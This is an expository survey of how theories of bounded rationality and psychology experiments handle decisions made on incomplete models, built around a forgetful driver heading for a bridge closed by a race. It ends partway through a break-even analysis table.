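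Leaving out an act can also lead the agent to investigate the wrong act first. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one act is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain act costs 0.2. If the third act is worth very little, the agent should investigate the first act first. If the third act is worth 1, the agent should start with the second. An agent that overlooked a third act worth 1 would therefore start with the first act instead of the second, even if its figures for everything else were correct.

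### Deciding how long to decide

Working out whether a computation is worth doing takes thought, and a driver who spends two minutes deciding whether to make a one-minute call has wasted time. The driver could first ask whether the decision is worth that thought, but answering this question takes thought too, and so on without end. In 1967, Savage asked whether decision theory could account for the time and effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

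Lipman (1991) offers an answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or an unknown sum that depends on whether a particular 500-digit number is prime. The agent could use a calculator to find out, but may not know whether the calculator can handle the problem. It could buy a book of algorithms, but may not know whether the book would help. Each way of reducing the uncertainty adds a new option, and the agent may be uncertain about that option too.

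Lipman asks whether this expansion ever ends. Let $F(O)$ be the options the agent has once we include every way of resolving its uncertainty about the options in $O$. Starting from the ordinary acts $A$, we get $F(A)$, then $F(F(A))$, and so on. The expansion ends if there is a set $O^*$ with

$$F(O^*)=O^*.$$

This set already includes every way of thinking further about the options in it. Lipman proves that such a set exists, but reaching it may require levels beyond the infinitely many finite ones, because an agent with all the options from the finite levels may still be unsure how to choose among them.

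In Lipman's view, it is the theorist, not the agent, who works through these levels while trying to describe the options as the agent sees them. Once the description is complete, the theorist can assume without contradiction that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it does not help an agent decide whether to stop looking. If the forgetful driver sees no reason to search memory, setting off at once seems best, and the driver still arrives at a closed bridge.

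Mongin (2000) is less optimistic about the regress. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, he uses a simple model of a firm's decision to argue that optimising is sometimes irrational, though he admits that this conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. According to Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), Mongin finds that the regress has a solution only if deliberation leads to the same act whatever the world is like. A driver who deliberated like that would take the bridge regardless of what the race organisers said.

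### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad discusses the regress alongside a second paradox, that a sensible way of deliberating can lead to an act that looks irrational. In his example, someone books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other requirements. This saves time, but they may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a more expensive one that is barely adequate. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

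One common solution, which Thorstad attributes to Herbert Simon and most of his successors, is to count an act as rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be reasonable not to check every sum that looks easy, since checking takes effort and most quick answers are right. But 10 cents is still a bad answer, and betting on it would be a bad choice even if it was reasonable not to check.

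Others lower the standard and count an act as rational if it is good enough. Thorstad replies that someone selling a house has no good reason to refuse a higher price that would bring no extra delay, risk or trouble, even if the lower price is good enough. He also doubts that lowering the standard stops the regress, because the seller still has to decide what counts as good enough.

His own solution is to judge each level separately, by whether the agent did the best thing available at that level. The person at the conference should have booked the better room, but may also have been right to use a quick method of choosing, because the time saved is a reason to use the method, not a reason to book the worse room. There is no paradox, because the two judgements are about different choices.

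Thorstad treats the regress in the same way. Agents don't have to solve the whole series at once, because they face a separate problem at each level where they are able to choose, probably only the first few. Each problem can have its own answer, and the answer to whether one should engage in twelfth-order deliberation may be no.

By Thorstad's standard, the forgetful driver chose the wrong route but may still have been right to set off without a long search of memory. The driver could not easily have known whether setting off was right, because that depends on the value of whole plans of inquiry. The standard applies whether or not the agent can calculate the answer, so it resolves the paradoxes without giving agents a way to work out when to stop searching.

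### Stopping without deciding to stop

An agent can follow a good stopping rule without having chosen it by deliberation. A driver may telephone ahead out of habit whenever the cargo is medicine, without weighing whether the call is worthwhile. Thorstad describes an increasingly popular view that people regulate their thinking largely by feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right. In studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle, people took longer and felt less sure than on similar problems with no tempting wrong answer. The feeling was therefore somewhat informative, even though many people still got the answer wrong.

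If a feeling of confidence can end deliberation directly, the regress does not arise, because the agent needs no further decision about when to stop. Whether the agent stops at a good moment then depends on how accurately the feeling reflects what is missing. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong has all the information needed to notice the mistake. But the forgetful driver has in mind only a model in which the bridge leads by 40 points, and may feel completely sure.

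Russell and Subramanian propose a similar approach for designing artificial agents. Type II rationality requires the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it may take an extreme amount of computation. They would instead judge the agent's program by how well it does over all the decisions it will face. An agent is "bounded optimal" if no other program its machine could run would do better in its environment. Such a program can use a quick stopping rule that is sometimes wrong. For example, if every delivery had the same odds as the driver's, always making a 2-point call about the bridge would gain 3 points per trip on average, with no calculation on the day.

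Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a best program must exist, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. Finding it is hard, because even a machine with 1,000 bits of program space could have up to 2<sup>1000</sup> different programs, a number with 302 digits. The best program also depends on the environment. For example, someone designing a stopping rule for a town without strikes would have no reason to make the driver ask about the pharmacist.

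### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) models a decision as the choice of an algorithm. The agent's utility depends partly on the algorithm's complexity, which may reflect its running time, memory use, size or how hard it is to think of. In the paper's main example, the agent is asked whether a number below 2<sup>40</sup> is prime. It wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and receives $1 if it passes.

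An agent that picked the algorithm after seeing the number would do best with one that simply printed the right answer, but the agent does not know which one that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent probabilities for how long each algorithm will take and whether its answer will be correct. This requires the model to include some mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime.

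They think that many agents would pass unless the answer was obvious, but that depends on how the number is chosen. About 96 per cent of the numbers below 2<sup>40</sup> are not prime, so if every number is equally likely, answering "not prime" without looking has an expected payoff of about $925. Working out the answer could add at most $75. If an opponent picks hard cases, passing may be sensible. The modeller has to specify how the number is chosen before the theory can determine how much calculation is worthwhile.

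The approach can explain some apparent biases. Suppose an agent must guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1 and can pay to read signals that are right 80 per cent of the time. After one signal, the agent's guess has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A second signal alone is worthless because it can only confirm the guess or produce a tie. But reading a second signal, and a third if the first two disagree, raises the chance to 89.6 per cent. If a correct guess is worth 1, this plan is worth following as long as each signal costs less than about 0.073. An agent can take this into account if it chooses a whole algorithm, but not if it evaluates each signal separately.

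Eventually the agent expects that another signal won't be worth processing, so it ignores all later evidence. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain why first impressions matter so much. Two people who begin with slightly different opinions may read the same evidence in the same order and end up disagreeing strongly. One becomes confident early and stops, while the other reads on and finds stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. Both may have stopped rationally, although the one who stopped early would have changed sides after reading the rest.

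When the effort of computation is counted, a fact can also matter because it makes other information quicker to find. In another example, a secret number worth $1 million is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits does not change the probability of any secret number, so the usual calculation gives this information no value. But it reduces the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, the race organisers' telephone number is not evidence about the bridge, but it helps the driver get that evidence more quickly.

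Such a model requires the modeller to specify the possible states, what the agent might know at the start, the acts, the probabilities and the utilities. An ordinary decision model requires these too, in some form. The modeller must also list the available algorithms, with the resources each one uses and the output it gives in each state. If the modeller leaves out "telephone the pharmacy before setting off", the agent can choose only the best of the other algorithms, however accurately the modeller has estimated the resources they use.

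## How do theories of bounded rationality let an agent act without the check?

A driver who cannot verify that a model includes everything relevant, or calculate when to stop checking it, still has to choose a route. Theories of bounded rationality permit an agent to act on an incomplete model, but they differ in how they treat the assumption that nothing left out would change the decision.

### Stopping at the first good option

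Herbert Simon proposed satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, which is the lowest value it will accept, and examines options one at a time. It takes the first that reaches the level and ignores the rest. The agent lowers the level if one option after another falls short, and raises it next time if acceptable options turn up easily.

With an aspiration level of 80, the driver would accept the bridge at 90 and never find out about a ferry worth 95. This is not a mistake by the satisficer's standard, because 90 exceeds 80 whatever else is available. Once the agent has found an acceptable act, it does not matter that the model leaves out a better one, so satisficing makes part of the sufficiency assumption unnecessary. But a missing fact about the accepted act still matters. A satisficer who has forgotten the race will drive to the closed bridge, just as a maximiser would.

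The usual justification for satisficing is that examining options takes time or effort. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and the agent loses 2 points for each one it examines.

| Aspiration level | Average number of options examined | Average value of the option taken | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

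The best level here is exactly 80. An agent who already has an option worth 80 has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one on the next look, and a better one would be worth 10 points more on average. The expected gain from looking is therefore 2 points, which equals the 2 points deducted for each look. If only half a point were deducted, the best level would be 90.

An agent who knew all this could calculate the level, and satisficing would then just be maximising with the cost of search included. The rule for adjusting the level is meant for an agent who lacks this knowledge. Someone who starts at 95 will usually reject several options and then rightly lower the level. But the adjustment relies on the agent's own estimates, so if the same forgotten fact makes every option look better than it is, the agent will see options pass easily and raise the level.

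### Ignoring information on purpose

Fast-and-frugal heuristics use only a small part of the available information. In one of them, take-the-best, an agent chooses between two options using cues, which are features that tend to go with the better option. The agent ranks the cues by how often each one points to the better option when it distinguishes between the two. It then compares the options on the first cue. If that cue favours one option, the agent chooses it and stops. Otherwise it moves to the next cue, and if no cue distinguishes the options, it guesses.

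For example, a dispatcher who wants the quicker of two roads might ask first whether each is free of roadworks, then whether it is a dual carriageway, then which is shorter. If only the north road is free of roadworks, the dispatcher chooses it, even if the south road is a dual carriageway and shorter, because later cues can never make up for an earlier one. *Bounded Rationality* notes that representing such rules numerically requires a kind of expected value that lets one thing count infinitely more than another, which the standard axioms forbid.

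Whether the unused cues could have changed the choice depends on how much each one matters. If a full comparison gives the three cues 4, 2 and 1 points, the first outweighs the other two together and the second outweighs the third, so take-the-best always agrees with the full comparison. If the cues are worth 4, 3 and 2 points, the south road wins the full comparison by 5 to 4, and take-the-best chooses the wrong road. The dispatcher can safely ignore the later cues in the first case, but only someone who knows the weights can tell which case it is.

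Defenders of these heuristics also claim that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. This can happen when an agent has only a few examples from which to estimate how much a cue matters. Suppose a driver knows from hundreds of trips that crossing town takes 20 minutes on average in dry weather, but has made the trip in the rain only four times. Trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and rain actually adds 2 minutes on average.

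If the driver predicts rainy trips from the average of those four, the average will typically be about 5 minutes away from the true figure of 22, so its mean squared error is 25. If the driver ignores the rain and always predicts 20, the prediction is off by 2 minutes and the squared error is only 4. No single number has a smaller total squared error for the four rainy trips than their average, so the average fits them at least as well as 20 does, yet it is worse at predicting new trips. The two methods would be equally good after 25 rainy trips, and with more than that the driver should take the rain into account.

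This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information cannot lower an ideal agent's expected utility. An ideal agent would give the average of the four trips only a small weight. Suppose it knows that weather effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the four rainy trips averaged 34 minutes, the agent would raise its estimate from 20 to only about 21.9. The mean squared error of this method is about 3.4, compared with 4 for ignoring the four trips and 25 for copying their average, so the ideal agent still gains a little from the information. Good's theorem compares an ideal agent with and without the information, whereas the argument for heuristics compares ignoring information with using it badly.

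Someone who uses take-the-best therefore need not assume that the unused cues would not change this particular choice. The rule's record over many choices in similar conditions justifies using it, but it can fail when conditions change. If the rain has flooded an underpass and adds 15 minutes, ignoring the rain produces a squared error of 225. A rule that has worked for a hundred deliveries will also send the driver to the bridge on the day of the race, and the driver could not tell from the rule's record that this day is different.

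### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

The qualification problem was that nobody can list everything that might stop a plan from working. McCarthy's circumscription lets a reasoner assume that nothing of the kind has happened unless the premises imply that it has. Suppose the driver's premises include two rules:

- If the bridge was open yesterday and nothing about it is abnormal, it is open today.
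- If there is a marathon and its route crosses the bridge, something about the bridge is abnormal.

The driver also knows that the bridge was open yesterday. In classical logic it does not follow that the bridge is open today, because something might be abnormal. To circumscribe "abnormal" is to consider only the situations in which as little is abnormal as the premises allow. These premises allow a situation with nothing abnormal, so the driver concludes that the bridge is open. If the driver adds the two facts about the race, every situation that the premises allow is abnormal, so the first rule no longer applies and the driver must withdraw the conclusion. (To conclude that the bridge is closed, the driver would need a further rule.)

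The sufficiency assumption is now explicit in the reasoning, as "nothing is abnormal", and the driver may rely on it unless the premises contradict it. This is reasonable if abnormal events are rare, but circumscription does not depend on how rare they are. Suppose the driver remembers the marathon but not its route. The premises still allow a situation with nothing abnormal, so if the method can also settle the route, the driver will conclude that the route avoids the bridge, despite giving a 0.4 chance that it crosses. Small risks can also add up. If a plan depends on 1,000 independent things, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being normal, the chance that all are normal is about 37 per cent.

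### Justified now and justified in the limit

In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), the philosopher John Pollock set out to answer the question "What should I do given that I am who I am", as opposed to what an ideal agent would do. His theory of belief separates the two questions. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he calls a belief justified if the agent's reasoning so far supports it, and warranted if it would still be justified after all possible relevant reasoning.

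Pollock's *Against Optimality* cites a 1980 result that no program, even one that ran forever, could list exactly the conclusions that reasoning of this kind supports. An agent therefore cannot wait until its conclusions are warranted, and has to act on what is justified at the time.

Most reasons people rely on are what Pollock calls prima facie reasons, which support a conclusion unless something defeats them. For example, the fact that an object looks red is a prima facie reason to think it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it removes this reason without giving a reason to think it is some other colour. Pollock calls such information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For a driver who sees an "open" sign at the bridge, news of a race across it is a rebutting defeater, while news that the sign has been stuck for a month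 is an undercutting one. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the driver learns that the race has been cancelled, the sign again supports the conclusion that the bridge is open.

Pollock holds that an agent with equally good reasons for two conflicting conclusions should believe neither. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, picking one to believe at random would be irrational. Picking an act at random may still be sensible, as when two picnic sites seem equally good. But a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not pick one to treat at random if the wrong treatment would do more harm than no treatment. Pollock concludes that an agent should first record its ignorance and then work out what to do about it.

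On this account, the forgetful driver's belief that the bridge is open seems to be justified but not warranted. The driver had a reason for the belief and had not yet constructed the argument that would defeat it, but did not have to show that no such argument existed. Pollock built this kind of reasoning into a computer program and explains in *OSCAR* that a generally intelligent agent must be able to function while ignorant of most matters of fact.

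The weakness of this standard is that an agent who thinks less will usually find fewer defeaters. A driver who never thinks about bridges may have a justified belief that a more thoughtful driver has had to give up. To prevent this, the theory would also have to specify how much an agent should think, a question that metareasoning only partly answers.

A justified belief is also not always a safe basis for action, as Pollock argues using a fair lottery with a million tickets. He denies that people are justified in believing that a given ticket will lose, as opposed to thinking it very unlikely to win. Anyone entitled to believe outright that the ticket will lose should refuse to buy it, whatever the prize. But if a ticket costs a dollar and the prize is a billion dollars, refusing is a mistake, because the ticket is worth $1,000 on average. The same caution applies to believing outright that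 nothing is missing from a model.

### Improving a plan piece by piece

Pollock also rejects the idea that an agent should look for the best plan. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivery is worth 10 at the first and 8 at the second. If recharging the battery afterwards is worth 5, then going to the second office and recharging is worth 13, more than the 10 for delivering to the first office alone. Going to the first office and recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the plan worth 13 might beat that. Pollock argues that an agent can nearly always extend a worse plan until it beats a better one, so there is usually no best plan.

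A plan for the agent's whole life would be an exception, because nothing could be added to it, but Pollock agrees with Savage that nobody could make one. He calculates that an agent that recognised only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for about 10<sup>90</sup> situations, which is more than his estimate of 10<sup>78</sup> elementary particles in the universe.

People can sometimes find the best plan without examining all these possibilities. In one of Pollock's examples, there are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes these only one time in ten, but it always removes the others. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table.

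Everyone Pollock asked quickly gave the best answer, to press each button once and never look. A first press earns $53 on average. Pressing again for a block that is still there earns only $8, because that block must be greasy. None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve the problem. A plan for every state of knowledge the player could reach would have to cover more than 10<sup>743</sup> states. So an agent can sometimes know that a huge number of possibilities are irrelevant without considering each one. In this example, though, the rules are complete and all the blocks are alike.

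For less tidy problems, Pollock proposes "locally global planning". The agent keeps a master plan, which combines everything it has so far decided to do, and looks for changes that would improve it. If $M$ is the master plan and $M\Delta C$ is the plan that results from making a change $C$, the marginal expected value of the change is

$$MEV(C,M)=EV(M\Delta C)-EV(M).$$

The agent should make a change if it adds value. If doing nothing is worth 0, a driver with no plan should adopt the bridge route, which adds 90. The driver should then keep to the bridge, because switching to the road would lose 40. If the driver remembers both facts about the race, switching gains 50, so the driver should turn round. This rule differs from satisficing because the agent never settles on an option as good enough. Any plan that is better than nothing is acceptable for now, but the agent should replace it whenever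 it finds a better one.

To make planning manageable, Pollock assumes that simple plans for achieving a goal are normally worth having, and that two plans together are ordinarily worth the sum of their values. He also assumes that feasible reasoning will reveal the exceptions, and that the agent can often repair conflicting plans without starting again. These assumptions are defeasible. They let the agent add an errand without reconsidering its whole life, so they serve much of the purpose of the sufficiency assumption.

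The assumption about exceptions is the hardest to defend. Pollock's model depends on the agent discovering interference between plans by ordinary reasoning, which did not bring the race to the driver's mind. *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* describes his model as better than simpler ones based on beliefs and desires, but incomplete, partly because it is solipsistic. It leaves out other people, such as a passenger who could mention the race.

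Some changes also have value only when made together, like the driver's two telephone calls. Pollock allows for this by letting a change consist of several additions and deletions at once, but the agent still has to think of the right combination.

### Letting the goal decide what is relevant

*The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (Kim 2012) defines a model as "sufficiently detailed" if the agent's preferences between acts would stay the same however much detail the agent added to the states and outcomes. In its example, Carl has inherited enough money for a snorkelling trip to the Maldives, but he would rather climb Everest, which he could afford if he invested the money and the investment did well. His model is sufficiently detailed if more detail would not change his preference between taking the trip and investing. This definition is close to the sufficiency assumption,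 although it does not cover missing acts. A stronger version also requires Carl's probabilities and utilities to stay the same.

Kim argues that if everything a person cares about counts, no model simple enough for them to grasp is sufficiently detailed. Thinking about the stock market may change Carl's confidence in the investment. Thinking about the summit may make him realise that a failed climb would be worse than no trip at all. Even if he adds both to his model, he has still not considered frostbite. The argument is more convincing for the stronger version, because a new consideration can easily change one of Carl's probabilities but may not change it enough to affect his choice.

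Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, also doubts that people have a complete set of preferences for a larger model to represent. In one experiment Kim describes, students chose between a job that paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one that paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later they had to name the salary that would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as the first offer. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first offer. Other experiments have found similar reversals, and Kim takes them as evidence that people construct their preferences for the decision at hand.

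Kim lets the agent's goal determine which outcomes are relevant. Suppose Carl's goal is to have an adventure, and he decides that this means going somewhere exotic and doing something dangerous. Only those two features of an outcome now matter. Carl must also make what Kim calls evidential assumptions, which fix the probabilities. He assumes that the investment will succeed only if the price of oil doubles, and that a doubling is as likely as heads on a fair coin.

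If a trip that is both exotic and dangerous is worth 100 to Carl, one that is only exotic 60, and staying at home 0, he should choose the Maldives, which has an expected value of 60 against 50 for the alternative. He can now ignore frostbite, because it is not part of the goal, and the stock market, because he has assumed that the chance is one half whatever the market does. Kim concludes that this small model is sufficiently detailed.

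An evidential assumption can determine what a piece of information means. In one of Kim's examples, John receives two cards from a pack that contains only the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades. He reveals that he has at least one ace, so the chance that he has both is one in five. Then he says that he has the ace of hearts. If he is answering the question "Do you have the ace of hearts?", the chance rises to one in three. If he is naming the suit of his ace, and would choose at random if he had both, it stays at one in five. A listener who assumes one or the other can settle on a probability without considering everything John might have said and why, but the probability will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

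Kim's account makes the sufficiency assumption true by restricting what the assumption covers. This works better for values than for facts. The driver can decide that only the delivery matters today and ignore the view from the bridge. But the race is directly relevant to the delivery, so caring only about the delivery does not exclude it. To exclude it, the driver would have to assume that the bridge has a 0.9 chance of being open whatever else is true. That assumption is false, so the model would be stable only because the driver had decided to ignore the race.

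The account may also be too lenient. Suppose Steve can take either of two bets with the same expected winnings, but he is certain to be flogged if he takes one of them. If his only goal is to make money, Kim's account allows him to be indifferent between them. Kim replies that Steve is rational given his goal but irrational in his choice of goal, because a goal that also included avoiding pain would never serve him worse. Choosing a goal is a decision too, so this reply risks the regress of deciding how to decide. Kim doubts that rationality requires people to go through every level of this regress. He adds that some goals could support themselves. For instance, someone who wants above all to be a good son could use that goal to decide which goals to have.

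### What an agent may take for granted

People usually take most things as known and reason from there, rather than assigning probabilities to everything that might go wrong. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, defends a version of the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on the choice they face, starting with a test. If someone choosing between two acts knows a fact, they should prefer the same act whether or not they take that fact as given.

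The driver's belief that the bridge is open passes this test, because the bridge is better than the road whether the driver allows for a closure (90 to 50) or takes it as given that the bridge is open (100 to 50). If arriving at a closed bridge were worth −1,000 instead of 0, a driver who allowed for a closure would value the bridge at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 and prefer the road. Taking it as given that the bridge is open would reverse this preference, so the driver would not know that it is open and should not take it for granted.

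The test gives strange results when the options are alike. Weatherson imagines someone choosing among several ten-dollar notes, each with the same small chance of being counterfeit. Given that a particular note is genuine, they would prefer it to the others, so by the test they do not know that any particular note is genuine. Given that all the notes are genuine, they would still have no preference, so by the test they can know that all are genuine. It makes no sense to know that all the notes are genuine without knowing it of any one of them. Weatherson credits Adam Zweber, Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne with raising this problem.

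His solution has two parts. The first is that taking a known fact as given must change neither the person's answer nor how they reach it. Being indifferent because all the notes carry the same risk involves different reasoning from being indifferent because there is no risk. This requirement removes the contradiction, but it could leave people knowing very little.

Weatherson therefore also denies that people should always maximise expected utility. Making a decision takes effort, and it can be rational to save some by ignoring small risks. A shopper takes the nearest can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg box to look for cracks without turning it over. Because the shopper ignores the small chance that the can has gone bad, their reasoning would be the same if they took it as given that the can is safe. Ignoring that chance does not stop them from knowing that the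 can is safe.

This gives an agent a reason to act on a model without checking everything outside it, because considering every small risk would take more effort than it is worth. But the reason applies only if the ignored risks are small. Shoppers have good grounds for thinking that the risk from a reputable shop's cans is small. The forgetful driver has not judged the race to be a small risk, because it never came to mind.

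The objection from high stakes is that an agent may not be able to take anything for granted in every situation. If the bridge has a chance *q* of being closed, and arriving at a closed bridge would be worth −*L*, the road becomes the better choice once *L* exceeds 50/*q* − 100. That threshold is 400 when *q* is one in ten and about 50 million when *q* is one in a million. For any belief that is less than certain, some possible loss is large enough to make the agent reconsider it.

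Weatherson accepts that a change in the practical situation can make someone lose knowledge. If one of the notes were plastic and impossible to forge, the person should choose that one, and would no longer know that the others were genuine. This seems sensible, since people do check more carefully when more depends on the answer. But agents have to know that the stakes are high to do this, and they usually estimate the stakes from the same model whose completeness is in doubt. A driver who has never thought of a damaged span believes that the worst result of taking the bridge is worth 0, when it is really −400.

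## Do people notice what a decision model leaves out, and which checks help?

An agent who cannot verify that a model is complete might still sense that something is missing. Decision analysts rely on this sense when they revise a model until its results no longer make anyone uneasy. The success of this method depends on how well people notice omissions, which psychologists have tested by removing part of a model, or part of the evidence, and seeing whether people allow for what is missing.

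### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail under a few headings. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one that listed reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six headings (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every hundred starting failures came under each heading. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six headings removed. The instructions warned everyone that the headings probably did not cover every possibility.

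Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing headings' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates, including those of professional mechanics who also did the task:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Headings removed | Share due to "all other problems" | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
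| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The "share due" is the total that people with the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics) gave to the removed headings and "all other problems" together. Students with the full tree gave "all other problems" alone 7.8 per cent. The first group in the table therefore moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems". Most of the rest went to the headings they could still see, such as the battery, whose share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

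The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. By the same calculation, they moved about two fifths of the missing share, noticeably better than the students, though the groups were small. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

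The error is measured against other people's estimates, since nobody counted real breakdowns. Some of it may have been reasonable. The instructions said the chart was there to help, so a student who knew little about cars might have assumed it showed the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, test this explanation, which they call credibility, and two others. These are availability, meaning that unlisted causes do not come to mind, and ambiguity about which causes belong under which heading. For example, someone might count a faulty starter as a battery problem.

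### The pull towards equal shares

The number of headings can affect people's estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people bias their probabilities towards an equal share for each event the analyst lists. They suggest that people start by treating the listed events as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know about each one.

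*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a term for prior belief. If that term gives each of $n$ headings an equal share, and $w$ is its weight, an event whose considered probability is $q$ receives

$$p=\frac{w}{n}+(1-w)\,q.$$

Suppose the driver's considered probability for an open bridge is 0.9 and the weight is one half. With the headings "open" and "closed", the driver would judge the bridge open with probability 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7. If a passenger split "closed" into nine separate causes, making ten headings in all, that probability would fall to 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The driver would then rate the bridge and the road equally, despite having learned nothing new about the bridge.

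This pull probably explains part of the fault-tree result. If people gave every heading an equal share, "all other problems" and the three removed headings would together receive four sevenths of the total (57 per cent) on the full tree, but "all other problems" would receive only 25 per cent on the shortened one. If the pull was equally strong on both trees, it could therefore lower the total by up to 32 points, so it could explain the mechanics' fall of 23 points. The students' totals fell by 33 and 38 points, and the students clearly did not give every heading an equal share, so something else must have contributed.

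These results make it risky to infer from a small figure for "something else" that a model leaves little out. The driver who allowed 2 per cent for unforeseen trouble might have chosen a similar figure however much the model left out.

### Objectives that people do not list

People might be better at listing what they themselves want than at listing a car's faults, which a student may not know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important choice. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a prepared list of about thirty, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

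| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives they had written down | Relevant objectives they recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course | 62 full-time students | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA course | 70 executive students | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 first-year students | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every study, people had failed to write down more than half of the objectives they later ticked. In the first study, 71 per cent of participants had missed at least one of their five most important objectives. In the second, participants ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these participants, 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 35 per cent had missed their most important objective.

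In the internship study, students had a week to think about a choice they were actually making. The researchers reminded them halfway through and encouraged them to consult other people. They still missed about as much. On a scale of importance from 1 to 9, they gave the objectives they had thought of an average rating of 7.4 and the ones they had missed 6.8. The researchers had also added an objective that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", and it averaged only 2.9, so the students were not simply giving everything on the list a high rating.

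In the first study, the people who wrote the fewest objectives did not recognise more of them later, which suggests that lack of effort does not explain the omissions. The matching was also loose. One student, for instance, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". Stricter matching would have made the students' own lists look even less complete.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. An objective can be very important to someone without affecting their choice. A student may care a great deal about pay, but if every internship on offer pays the same, leaving pay out of the model does not change which one is best. The studies therefore show that people's lists of objectives are incomplete, but not how often a complete list would have changed their choice.

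### Half of the information

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who honks at a car that remains stopped at a junction. The driver behind cannot see the woman pushing a pram across the road, and does not wonder whether something is out of view.

To test this, Gehlbach and colleagues asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The rest read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side, with 503 people reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate.

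In the control group, 55 per cent recommended a merger, compared with about 88 per cent of those who had read only the case for merging and about 23 per cent of those who had read only the case against. Yet those who had read only one case rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with the control group's 65.

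The finding about adequacy is weaker than it sounds because the scale combined five questions, about whether the information was relevant, believable, important, trustworthy and sufficient in quantity. A reader who has seen four relevant and trustworthy facts can truthfully rate them highly on most of these questions without believing the information is complete. When asked more directly whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, all the groups averaged around two thirds of the scale, and all said they still had questions.

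The readers' greater confidence can be reasonable in itself, because three arguments for a merger and none against it support a merger more strongly than three on each side. But a one-sided article is also a reason to suspect that somebody has left out the other side, and readers do not seem to have made much allowance for this. They may have been less careful than they would be in real life, because they had no particular stake in a fictional school and no way to look for more arguments.

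Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to stick to their first opinion after reading the missing arguments. About two thirds of each group did, but overall the two groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group, contrary to the prediction. Their average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. People could use the missing information once they had it, even though its absence had not bothered them. Similarly, the forgetful driver would turn round at once if a passenger mentioned the race.

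### How far would an input have to move?

If unease is a poor guide, an agent can turn to checks that do not depend on it. Break-even analysis asks how far one input of a model would have to move before the verdict changed. These are the break-even values for the driver's original model:

| Input | Value in the model | Value at which the two routes are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge is open | 0.9 | 0.5 |
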